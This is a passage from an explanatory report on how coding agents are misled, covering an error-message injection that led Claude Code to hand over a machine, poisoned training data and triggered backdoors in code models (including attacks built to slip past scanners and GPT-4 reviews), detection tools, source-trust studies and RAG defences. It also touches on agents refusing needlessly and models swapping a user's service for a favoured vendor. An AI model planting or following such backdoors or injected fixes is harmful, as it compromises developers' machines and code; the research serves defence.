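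The posts, the packages and the behaviour of the code are documented. JFrog infers that the person who wrote the posts was probably also behind the packages. It doesn't say how many people followed the advice, and it names no AI agent among the victims. The user later replaced the text of the issues with a single letter, so anyone who opens them now won't see the recommendation.

The case still matters for coding agents because developers often ask them to work through a project's open issues, where an agent might read a false fix without searching for anything. The posts count as false advice because they gave no orders to an AI system. Some later packages included Solana code that looked functional, so the replacement might have seemed sound in a quick test.

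### A repair suggested by an error message

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a borderline case, a demonstration from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent followed a repair suggested in an error message, which gave an attacker control of the machine with the developer's own permissions.

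Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, but the message was more like a false install instruction than an order aimed at a model. It looked like ordinary help for anyone who had skipped a setup step, and many developers would probably have followed it too. Unlike in the search cases, the developer had already chosen the project, and running a stranger's code is risky with or without an agent. The agent adds to the risk because it may treat the suggested repair as a routine part of the task and run it before anyone has checked what it does. Hall and Engelbrecht describe a successful attack but give no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often Claude Code would do the same.

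## Insecure habits learned from poisoned training data

A coding agent may write insecure code because its model learned the fault from tampered training data before the task began. Everything in the model's input can then be sound, so a developer could read every page the agent opened and find nothing wrong. When a web page or a skill misleads an agent, by contrast, a record of the session shows where the advice came from.

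### How bad examples change a suggestion

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss,

L(θ) = −Σ log P(next piece | preceding text, θ),

where the sum runs over the training text. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. If many training files use an unsafe setting for a certain task, making that setting more probable wherever the task comes up reduces the loss. The calculation takes no account of whether the setting is safe.

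In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) show that poisoned training data can make a model that suggests code as a developer types favor an insecure option. In one test, the model had to suggest an encryption mode in a file from an open-source project. It gave the mode that the project uses a probability of 91.7%, and gave 3.8% to ECB, a weak mode that reveals repetition because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. After extra training on files the researchers had prepared, the model gave ECB a probability of 100.0% at the same point.

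An attacker can try to make the model give the insecure suggestion every time the task comes up, or only when a trigger is present. In the second case, the usual evaluations can miss the fault because the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker with no special access can publish code or web pages and hope that a company collects them for training, but cannot influence how the company filters the material and may never learn whether it used any. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, offers a better chance because a few bad files make up a larger share of the data and teams often build these datasets from public repositories. Some services also train on users' ratings of answers, so an attacker can influence the model by submitting ratings. An attacker who trains and publishes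 a model controls the whole training process but has to persuade developers to download the model.

In most of the experiments below, the researchers put the bad examples into the training set themselves, much as some retrieval studies put the poisoned document into the prompt. The success rates therefore apply only if an attacker has already managed to get bad examples collected as training data, which may be the hardest step.

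### Attacks on code completion, 2020 to 2024

In a 2021 security conference paper, Schuster and colleagues trained two models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One, based on GPT-2, had a little over 100 million parameters. The other was Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its code editor. In the data poisoning tests, the attacker could add files to the training data but could not see or change anything else. The attacker added at least 800 files to promote three insecure choices: an outdated protocol for secure connections, a setting that makes passwords easier to guess, and the ECB encryption mode.

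After the attack, the GPT-2 model's first suggestion was the insecure choice in 100% of test files for the encryption mode (ECB), 90.5% for the protocol and 77.4% for the password setting. None of these rates was above 2.2% before the attack. Pythia was harder to poison. It essentially never suggested ECB first, but it suggested the outdated protocol first in 39.5% of files. Both models stayed about as accurate on ordinary completions, so a general benchmark would not have revealed the change.

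The researchers also tried to mislead only the developers of a particular project. With data poisoning, the GPT-2 model suggested ECB first in 49.5% of the targeted projects' files but also in 22.0% of other files. When the attacker could train the model directly, the rates were 73.6% and 0.3%, so the attack was more precise and harder for anyone outside the target to notice.

A company could defend itself against this first attack by scanning its training files for insecure code. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, assumed that the company does so, and designed two attacks whose files such a scan would miss. They fine-tuned models of 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on code that included the poisoned files. For the smaller model, with 0.2% of the fine-tuning set poisoned, they report the share of relevant prompts for which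 at least one of several completions was insecure:

| Attack | At least one insecure in 10 completions | At least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, unconcealed attack | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| First concealed attack | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |

TrojanPuzzle concealed the most and succeeded least, which suggests that its examples were harder for the model to learn from. For all three attacks, the measure can overstate the risk to a developer who looks at only one suggestion, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of its ten completions is insecure. If 41.9% of prompts met that standard, the share of individual completions that were insecure could be anywhere from 4.2% to 41.9%.

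Even a concealed attack of this kind can eventually be detected, because the model writes the insecure code in plain form, where a scanner can find it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, assumed a more careful victim, who scans both the fine-tuning data and the model's output. They report that their attack, CodeBreaker, got past five static analysis tools and reviews by GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 at both stages. Tools newer than those of 2024 may recognise the disguised code.

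All three studies tested older models that completed a line or a function as the developer typed. A current agent can run tests and review its work, and the unpoisoned agents in the study by Sun and colleagues could often identify the bug in their own code when asked. None of the three studies tested whether a poisoned model would recognise a fault that its training data had presented as normal.

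### Votes from ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has no access to any dataset and can only write prompts and vote the replies up or down. The attacker gets the model to produce an unwanted answer some of the time and upvotes it when it appears. The service later trains the model to make upvoted replies more likely.

In the coding test, the insecure answer switched off the check that a program is connecting to the right server, the same kind of fault as in the most-copied Stack Overflow snippet. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious. Afterwards, 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding requests had the fault. Given a secure and an insecure version to choose from, the model chose the insecure one 53% of the time. The 60% is a total, not an increase, so some of those solutions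 might have had the fault even without the malicious ratings.

Insecure code was easier to plant than false facts. In one test, the researchers tried to convince the model that an invented animal existed. After 2,000 ratings, the model often chose the false statement in multiple-choice questions but kept to its original knowledge when it answered freely. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false claim appeared in only 16% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows than to teach it something new. If so, code models are especially exposed, because their training data contains many insecure patterns that a small amount of poisoning could make them prefer.

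Honest users' votes may not outweigh such an attack. In a multiple-choice test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%, even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings. But the ordinary ratings came from a general-purpose collection, so few of them are likely to have contradicted the false news directly, whereas many users of a real service might downvote the insecure answer itself.

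The training method also made a large difference. When the model learned from pairs of answers instead of single votes, the rate for the invented animal was about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main results, but their main method had reached 51% to 65% in the same kind of multiple-choice test. They don't report testing the second method on insecure code. They also simulated the voting instead of attacking a live service, which might detect hundreds of similar votes from one account.

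### A poisoned model offered for download

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the most control. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a secure coding assistant and waits for developers to install it. The trigger is a property that a developer's code may already have, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the developer's prompts.

The main tests used a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers made a separate poisoned model for each of five weaknesses and tested each model on three sets of Python programs: model-generated programs, real programs for relevant tasks, and real programs picked at random. The table gives the share of completions with the weakness.

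| Weakness | Generated programs, with trigger | Relevant real programs, with trigger | Relevant real programs, no trigger | Random real programs, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
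| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

On the relevant real programs, the original model had these weaknesses in 0% to 4.2% of completions, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the triggered cases. The highest figures, around 95%, come from programs in which the weakness could easily arise. On random programs, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 83.2%, partly because many have no database query or web page that could be written insecurely.

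Instructing the model to avoid the weakness in question did not help; the triggered rates changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. A general security reminder had noticeably reduced the effect in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the bad example was in the project rather than in the model's parameters.

The poisoned models scored lower than the original on standard programming benchmarks. Tran and colleagues summarise the loss as less than 5%, but their results show drops of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points. A careful user who compared the scores might notice the drop, although many legitimate fine-tuned models also lose some general ability.

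Scanning the finished program for vulnerabilities could be another defence. The researchers counted a completion as vulnerable if CodeQL, a static analysis tool, flagged it, so a developer who ran the same checks would have received a warning in every case they counted. They also report that the attack still worked against a different scanner, so the protection depends on the choice of tool.

### How many bad documents an attacker needs

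Most earlier work measured poison as a percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a tiny percentage is an enormous amount of text, so attacks on such models seemed impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

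The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

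Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. For the largest model, this was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1%, as an earlier study had assumed, would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

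Gibberish is very different from insecure code. Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it directly in a newly trained model, whereas measuring insecure code reliably would have required further training for programming. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or for planted faults in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

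The figure of 250 may also not apply to insecure habits that have no trigger. Ordinary text hardly ever contains an attacker's trigger, so extra clean documents give the model little evidence against the planted behaviour. Without a trigger, poisoned examples compete with every sound example of the same task, and a larger collection usually has more of those. The number of poisoned examples needed would then probably grow with the number of sound ones on that topic, as it does when poisoned documents compete for places in a retrieval system's results.

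The attacker also still has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Finding poisoned examples before or after training

Poisoned examples without a trigger are hard to find because they look like ordinary data. Each one pairs a normal task description with working code that has a security weakness. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three kinds of detection on 1,200 Python training samples, up to 20% of them poisoned.

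Two of the methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, examine the numbers inside a trained model as it processes each sample, on the assumption that poisoned samples will stand out. Improta scored them by their F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that are really poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned samples that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

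Across three small models, the best detection scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, where a perfect detector scores 1. Both came with a fifth of the data poisoned. Spectral signatures may have scored low partly because the test used the model's internal representation of the task description, and that description was the same in the sound and poisoned versions. Schuster and colleagues had found the same two methods inadequate in 2020. Even with the attacker's own files as a guide, the methods wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files.

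Static analysis of the code itself did better:

| Share of data poisoned | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 | 0.70 |

The scanner found about 60% of the poisoned samples in each test. Its F1 score rose with heavier poisoning because there were more poisoned samples to find and fewer false alarms. Real attacks may poison a much smaller share of the data. Suppose 200 of 100,000 samples are poisoned, the same 0.2% share as in the TrojanPuzzle experiment. If the scanner finds 60% of them and flags clean samples as often as it did in Improta's unpoisoned dataset (91 of 1,200), it will flag about 120 poisoned samples and 7,600 clean ones. Fewer than one in 60 flagged samples would be poisoned.

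The scanner raises so many false alarms that a scan can hardly prove somebody attacked the dataset. It can still be a useful filter, because a company could delete everything the scanner flagged and lose less than 8% of its data. That would remove most of the crudely poisoned examples, along with other insecure code, but not examples that an attacker had disguised to evade that scanner.

Users can also test the finished model without seeing its training data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this called CodeScan. It gives the model many harmless, unfinished programs that involve the same kind of task and tries different ways of starting the next line. If the model keeps producing the same code structure across programs, another model checks whether that structure is insecure.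 CodeScan compares structure rather than exact wording because a model may write the same fault with different variable names.

In tests on 117 models with up to 34 billion parameters, CodeScan was more than 97% accurate at telling poisoned models from clean ones. The attacks included TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. An earlier detector designed for general language models recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the beginning of that code.

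CodeScan works only for weaknesses that the user names in advance, and the tests covered three. An attacker who chose a less obvious weakness could avoid detection. The accuracy figure comes from models that researchers had poisoned with known methods, so accuracy may be lower for unpublished attacks.

### Poisoned training compared with poisoned retrieval

A poisoned model affects every user who asks for the kind of code it learned to write insecurely, including those with a carefully checked knowledge base or no web access, whereas a poisoned page affects only the agents that read it. Gadey and colleagues' examples also rarely affected requests they were not written to match. If the attacker has used a trigger, the poisoned model affects only users whose input contains it.

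Poisoned training data can reach more widely than a poisoned web page, but it takes longer to work. A page can mislead an agent on the day it appears, and its author can check the result and revise it. Poison in public training data has no effect until a company collects it, trains a model on it and releases the model. By then, a malicious package may have disappeared from its registry, or a fraudulent domain may have expired. An insecure coding pattern suits this method better because it keeps working for as long as people write that kind of program.

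Correcting the original page doesn't help once a model has learned the fault. According to *Scam2Prompt* (2025), the bad material can also remain in datasets that companies have already collected, and so pass into future models after the source has gone. How well the fault survives further training depends on the attack. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour. Such training helped less when Tran and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure programs. Depending on the weakness, the rate at which the trigger produced insecure code fell by at most 12 percentage points or didn't fall at all.

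Schuster and colleagues had more success with a repair that removes little-used parts of the network and then retrains the rest on clean code. It cut the rate at which the GPT-2 model suggested ECB first from 100% to 0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary completions by about two percentage points. Pythia's accuracy fell by about seven points, and the outdated protocol still came first in 7.3% of files. The repair requires access to the model's parameters and a trustworthy set of clean code, which the user of a commercial service doesn't have.

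However, a poisoned model isn't always harder to fix than a poisoned document. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for all its users at once, whereas nobody could correct every copy of the false package name that Eriksen traced. Poisoned models that people have downloaded are the hardest to fix, because the publisher can't recall the copies and wouldn't want to if it were the attacker.

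Retrieval attacks and poisoned training data leave different evidence. After a retrieval attack, an investigator can look up what the agent read, remove the page and run the task again. If the model itself was poisoned, the investigator may be unable to tell from a single answer whether a fault was planted or was an ordinary mistake. They have to look for a pattern across many answers and then trace it to particular training files, which usually only the model's developer can do.

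### Evidence from deployed models

None of these studies identifies a deployed coding model that an attacker is known to have poisoned through its training data. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted documents to a finished assistant. Live web search better explains the case of the fake Solana interface, which is sometimes cited as a real example. *Scam2Prompt* starts from this case and audits models in commercial use by giving them normal programming requests and checking whether their code contains the addresses of scam sites. If a model produces such an address without a web search, it probably learned the address in training. That wouldn't show that anyone had planted it to mislead a model, since scammers also publish these addresses to catch people.

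The insecure file server that Akhoundali and colleagues traced was apparently an honest mistake, but it is better evidence that a specific fault can pass from public code into deployed models.

A model can develop something like a trigger without an attacker. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for such faults in six code models that nobody had deliberately poisoned, across 44 scenarios that varied the model, the task and the wrong answer they sought. Certain ordinary features of code, such as variable names, could push the models toward wrong answers, and the researchers traced part of the problem to accidental patterns in the training data. The tasks were mainly finding defects, searching or summarising code, and similar work, so the study doesn't show that these features make a model write insecure programs. But because triggers can arise by accident,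 finding a suspicious one in a deployed model would not be enough to prove an attack.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no attack has happened. Companies rarely publish the training data of their leading models, and the code produced by a successful attack would look much like the ordinary insecure code that models already write.

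## How an agent can judge whether a source is reliable

A coding agent can judge whether a page is reliable before acting on it, though it can't inspect the data its model was trained on. In one task it may read a vendor's manual, a forum answer and a stranger's README file, which may contradict each other.

### Trust in a publisher and trust in a claim

A publisher's overall reliability doesn't determine whether it is right about a particular point. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, take this distinction from research on how people judge testimony, in which Sperber and colleagues separate vigilance about who is speaking from vigilance about whether the content is consistent.

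A payment company knows its own library better than anyone, so its manual is strong evidence about the library's functions. The manual is weaker evidence about who owns a package name in a public registry today, because the company doesn't control the registry. An anonymous forum answer may deserve little trust as a whole but still contain a claim, such as the new name of a renamed function, that the agent can confirm in seconds by checking the installed library.

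An agent also can't assume that everything a trusted page points to is reliable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks a model to judge a tool separately from the address or party it contacts, since a reputable tool can still send data to an unreliable destination. The same applies to an install command, because the manual that gives the command, the registry that hosts the package and the package itself may belong to three different owners.

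### What each sign can show

Official origin is probably the best single sign that a source is reliable on questions about the publisher's own product. It fails when the publisher makes a mistake, as in the llms.txt study that Schneier discussed, where companies' own files named packages nobody owned. It also fails when somebody has altered the page. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a user tells an assistant to follow the security updates on a company wiki, but an attacker has added steps that switch off two-factor authentication. The *Model Spec* recommends that the assistant ask before changing anything.

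An agent can also mistake an imitation for the original. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) found in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that many models treated an organisation's name, web address and social media handle much the same when they looked alike, which an impersonator could exploit. When these looked different, the models could fail to link them. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its name but only 53% under its handle. An agent should therefore compare the full address with one it already has from another source, such as the user's project files.

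The software version a page covers is more useful than the page's date, because the agent can compare it with the installed version. A recent date may only mean that someone corrected a typo, and an old page may still be right if the function it describes never changed. Dates are also easy to fake. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) do not rely on timestamps or search rankings because attackers can manipulate both.

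An author's long record of sound work makes carelessness less likely, and a convincing record takes an attacker time to build. Attackers do build them, though, and those behind the FakeGit campaign forged both projects and developer identities. A good record also applies only to its own subject, so a respected graphics developer may know little about encryption. Models partly account for this. When Khan and colleagues attributed papers to different journals and conferences, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers.

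If a page calls a package the standard choice but hardly anyone uses it, something is wrong. High usage is much weaker evidence that code is safe, because people choose code that works, and the most-copied insecure snippet on Stack Overflow did work. Models also differ in how they treat popularity. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that all 13 models tested favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, whereas some of the models Khan and colleagues tested preferred sources with fewer followers.

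An agent can ignore a statement that code is "secure" or "audited", because anyone can write one, and the poisoned examples by Gadey and colleagues included such comments too. A specific claim is more useful because the agent can test it. For example, the agent can check whether code "rejects paths outside the log folder", but "production-ready" is too vague to test.

The best evidence about what a function does is the library's source code. If a page describes three arguments and the installed version accepts two, the page is wrong for that version, whoever wrote it. But matching the source code shows that the advice will run, not that it is safe. An insecure example can match the library perfectly, as the 1,024-bit encryption keys did, and a malicious package can come with documentation that describes every function correctly but doesn't mention the theft.

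### What agreement among pages is worth

Several pages with the same advice seem more convincing than one, but how much they add depends on whether they are independent. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

odds after = odds before × P(page gives the advice | sound) / P(page gives the advice | unsound).

In an invented example, an agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%) that a piece of advice is sound. An independent page is three times as likely to give the advice when it is sound as when it is unsound, so each page that gives it triples the odds.

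| Further pages that give the advice | Calculation | Odds that it is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent pages | 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 108 to 1 | 99% |
| Three copies of one page | 4 × 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Three pages of a kind anyone can plant at will | 4 × about 1 | about 4 to 1 | about 80% |

The advice is unsound one time in 109 with three independent pages (about 99% sound) and one time in 13 with three copies (about 92% sound), so an agent that mistakes copies for independent pages underestimates the risk by a factor of about eight.

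Planted pages add almost no evidence that advice is true, because an attacker promoting false advice will publish as many pages as it takes to convince people. An agent is then about as likely to find three pages supporting the advice if it is false as if it is true. Planted pages supported the fake Solana interface in this way.

An agent can judge whether sources are independent only indirectly, by looking for signs of copying such as identical wording, the same unusual variable names or, as with the package name that Eriksen traced, the same mistake. Different language models often invent the same package name, so two tutorials written by models can share an error even if neither copied the other. Together, they should count as weaker evidence than two independent pages.

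### Checking the claim itself

A direct check can provide as much evidence as several pages. Suppose 95% of sound claims pass a check and only 5% of unsound ones do. If the odds that a claim is sound start at 4 to 1, a pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19, raising them to 76 to 1, or about 99%. A failure divides them by 19, leaving a probability of about 17%. Even if three independent pages had raised the odds to 108 to 1, a failed check would reduce them to about 6 to 1, so the agent should investigate the failure instead of trusting the majority.

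These figures apply only if the check would usually catch unsound advice. Looking up a name in the registry, for example, doesn't protect against a malicious package that is already registered. The agent also has to find out who publishes the package, when it first appeared and whether the project that supposedly made it links to it. It shouldn't start from links on the page it doubts, because whoever wrote the page also chose the links.

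The agent can check names, arguments and default settings against the installed library and its release notes. It can check behaviour with a test, but only if the faulty version would fail that test. To test the log-file function, the agent has to request a file outside the folder and make sure the testing tool sends the path unchanged.

An agent can read a package's registry record and files before installing it. Installing the package to see what it does is a bad test, because installation can run the package's code.

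### How models weigh sources

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran one of the first detailed tests of how models choose between conflicting sources. They gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 a disputed yes-or-no question with two real web paragraphs that supported opposite answers, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with. Relevance to the question had the strongest effect. Adding a sentence that said the text was about the question made a paragraph noticeably more persuasive, while scientific references or a neutral tone had little effect or even made it less persuasive. The test left out web addresses and dates, so the models could not have judged the publisher. These models are now old, but retrievers have a similar bias towards relevance.

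Later studies did name the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This is a sensible rough order, but repetition could overturn it. The researchers set one government source against social media posts in three ways:

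| Support for the social media version | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, with the information printed twice | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the information printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, with the information printed once | 6.2 points |

In the odds example, a second independent source should matter much more than a second copy, which should have no effect. These models did nearly the opposite. Repeating a post from the same account had almost as much effect as repeating it from a second account, while a second account that didn't repeat the text had little effect. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

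Schuster and colleagues made the models choose an answer at once, without reasoning or looking anything up, so a current agent may do better. When they repeated the test with an option to say that the question couldn't be answered, most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the input settled the conflict.

When agents run their own searches, a source's familiar name can outweigh its content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They examined pairs of results where one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it disfavoured, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% with two neutral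 sites.

Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a well-known hotel site might offer easier refunds that no one listed as a requirement. But when Song and colleagues kept an item's text the same and changed only the site's name, the agents selected it more often under a favoured name. Khan and colleagues had little success with prompts telling models to disregard their preferences, but Song and colleagues reduced them with prompts that supplied missing information about the items or warned the model against making assumptions about the site. Supplying missing information is promising for coding agents, because a registry can often provide it.

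Models can also fail to use knowledge they have. Pradhan and Goley showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number and one disagreed with the rest. They measured that source's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (source's estimate − others' average),

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the lone source's number. If the others average 82%, the lone source says 49% and the model answers 60%, the influence is (60 − 82)/(49 − 82) ≈ 0.67.

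In some versions, the lone source supported its number with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 people. These statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Yet when the researchers showed the six models only that claim and asked for a statistical review, each model identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. The models were much worse at spotting a subtler fault in a marketing example, and they also criticised every valid claim. In the full chat, they seldom questioned the margin in their written reasoning, and when they did, they often relied on the source anyway.

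Pradhan and Goley got mixed results when they prompted models to check statistics. The prompt reduced the influence of impossible and valid statistics on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about equally. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished between them to a useful degree: the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that such prompts produce blanket scepticism therefore fits Sonnet 4.5 better than Opus 4.5.

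Other results suggest that models need more than a reminder. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models' confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable their evidence was. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers, and its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

None of these studies used coding tasks, and evidence on coding agents that verify advice is mostly indirect. In some runs of the Context Hub and FakeGit tests, the agent avoided the bad advice, but neither test was designed to measure how often agents check a claim before acting on it. Because models respond unevenly to prompts, it seems safer for the agent software to run important lookups automatically and show the model the results than to rely on the model to run them.

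### Limiting the influence of any one document

A retrieval system usually puts all its passages into one prompt, where a single bad passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG, a method by Xiang and colleagues, divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

One version extracts the keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Suppose the system reads ten passages one at a time and keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers. An attacker who controls one passage can add a false package name to only one of the ten answers, whatever the passage says. Another version combines the probabilities that the model gives for the next piece of text after reading each group of passages. Every probability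 lies between 0 and 1, so one group can change the total only by a limited amount.

This limit makes it possible to prove, for some questions, that the answer will stay correct whatever an attacker writes in up to a fixed number of passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer to 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and could guarantee none. Answers without a guarantee may still stay correct under a real attack, and in tests with known attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

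The guarantee requires useful, sound passages to outnumber malicious ones, and the evaluation focused on cases such as one malicious passage among ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method of the same kind, has a similar default of one poisoned text among eight. These ratios are realistic if a trusted search engine ranks the pages and the attacker gets only one near the top. They would not cover the Python and Rust attacks by Ye and colleagues, which got several altered documents into each prompt.

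If a system gives each passage one vote, three copies of one false page get three votes. The system could reduce this problem by giving each publisher or original text one vote instead, but it would first have to recognise the copies.

Separate answers take more computing, because the model has to respond once for each group and again at the end. The method also suits short factual answers better than programs. Ten correct versions of a function may have few lines in common, so voting on the code itself would be hard. Voting on which package to install or which encryption mode to use would be much easier, and false advice often targets those choices.

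### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on outside material, though most of it concerns instructions hidden in text rather than false facts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. It also says to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites" and to treat any instructions in such content as information. This guidance is sound, but it leaves the model to work out which websites are unreliable.

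The *Model Spec* ranks sources by how much the user probably knows about them and controls them. A file of agent instructions in the project folder deserves more trust than an unknown text file among the downloads, and "a random web page should not be trusted at all". That quotation comes from a passage about whether to follow instructions, and an agent that applied it to every fact on the web would have no reason to search.

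The same document says a coding assistant should follow relevant README files and code comments, because a user who asks for a feature normally wants that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) call this implicit authority, which applies when following the instruction matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. A false install command in a README is hard to handle under this rule, because installing a package looks routine and the user may well have wanted it. The rule only leads the model to ask if it recognises that the command could do serious harm.

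According to the release notes, OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is related to the problem of false advice. The *Model Spec* sets goals and doesn't measure behaviour, and its 2025 version states that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it.

### The costs of caution

Checks take time, and an agent that investigates every function name will be slow and expensive. A check is worth making when

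P(unsound) × loss if unsound × share of faults the check catches > cost of the check.

Suppose an agent has advice that three independent pages support, which is unsound one time in 109, and can run a check that costs 10 cents and catches 95% of faults. For a throwaway script in which a mistake would cost $5, the check would save about 4 cents on average, less than it costs, so the agent should skip it. For a package that could expose passwords worth $10,000, the check would save about $87 on average, so the agent should run it. The amounts are invented, but they show why evidence that is good enough for one action can be far too weak for another.

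If an agent asks the user about a source instead of checking it, the user has to spend the time. OpenAI warns that users who are asked to confirm too many trivial actions could start approving everything automatically, which would make the important requests useless too. A question is more helpful after the agent has looked into the source itself and can say what it found.

Too much suspicion also leads to unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's constitution says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially" safe. Some good libraries are documented only on a volunteer's blog, and an agent that rejects such pages outright can't help with those libraries. Warnings can also make a model ignore good examples, as in the web tasks by Sun and colleagues.

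The problem users are least likely to notice is a bias towards large vendors. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing code preferred particular providers, such as Google, and sometimes replaced a service in the user's own code with a preferred provider's. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites other work in which models chose widely used libraries over less popular ones that did the same job. In the searches by Song and colleagues, a better item generally lost more by coming from a disfavoured site than a worse item gained by coming from a favoured one, which puts small projects that models have learned to avoid at a disadvantage.

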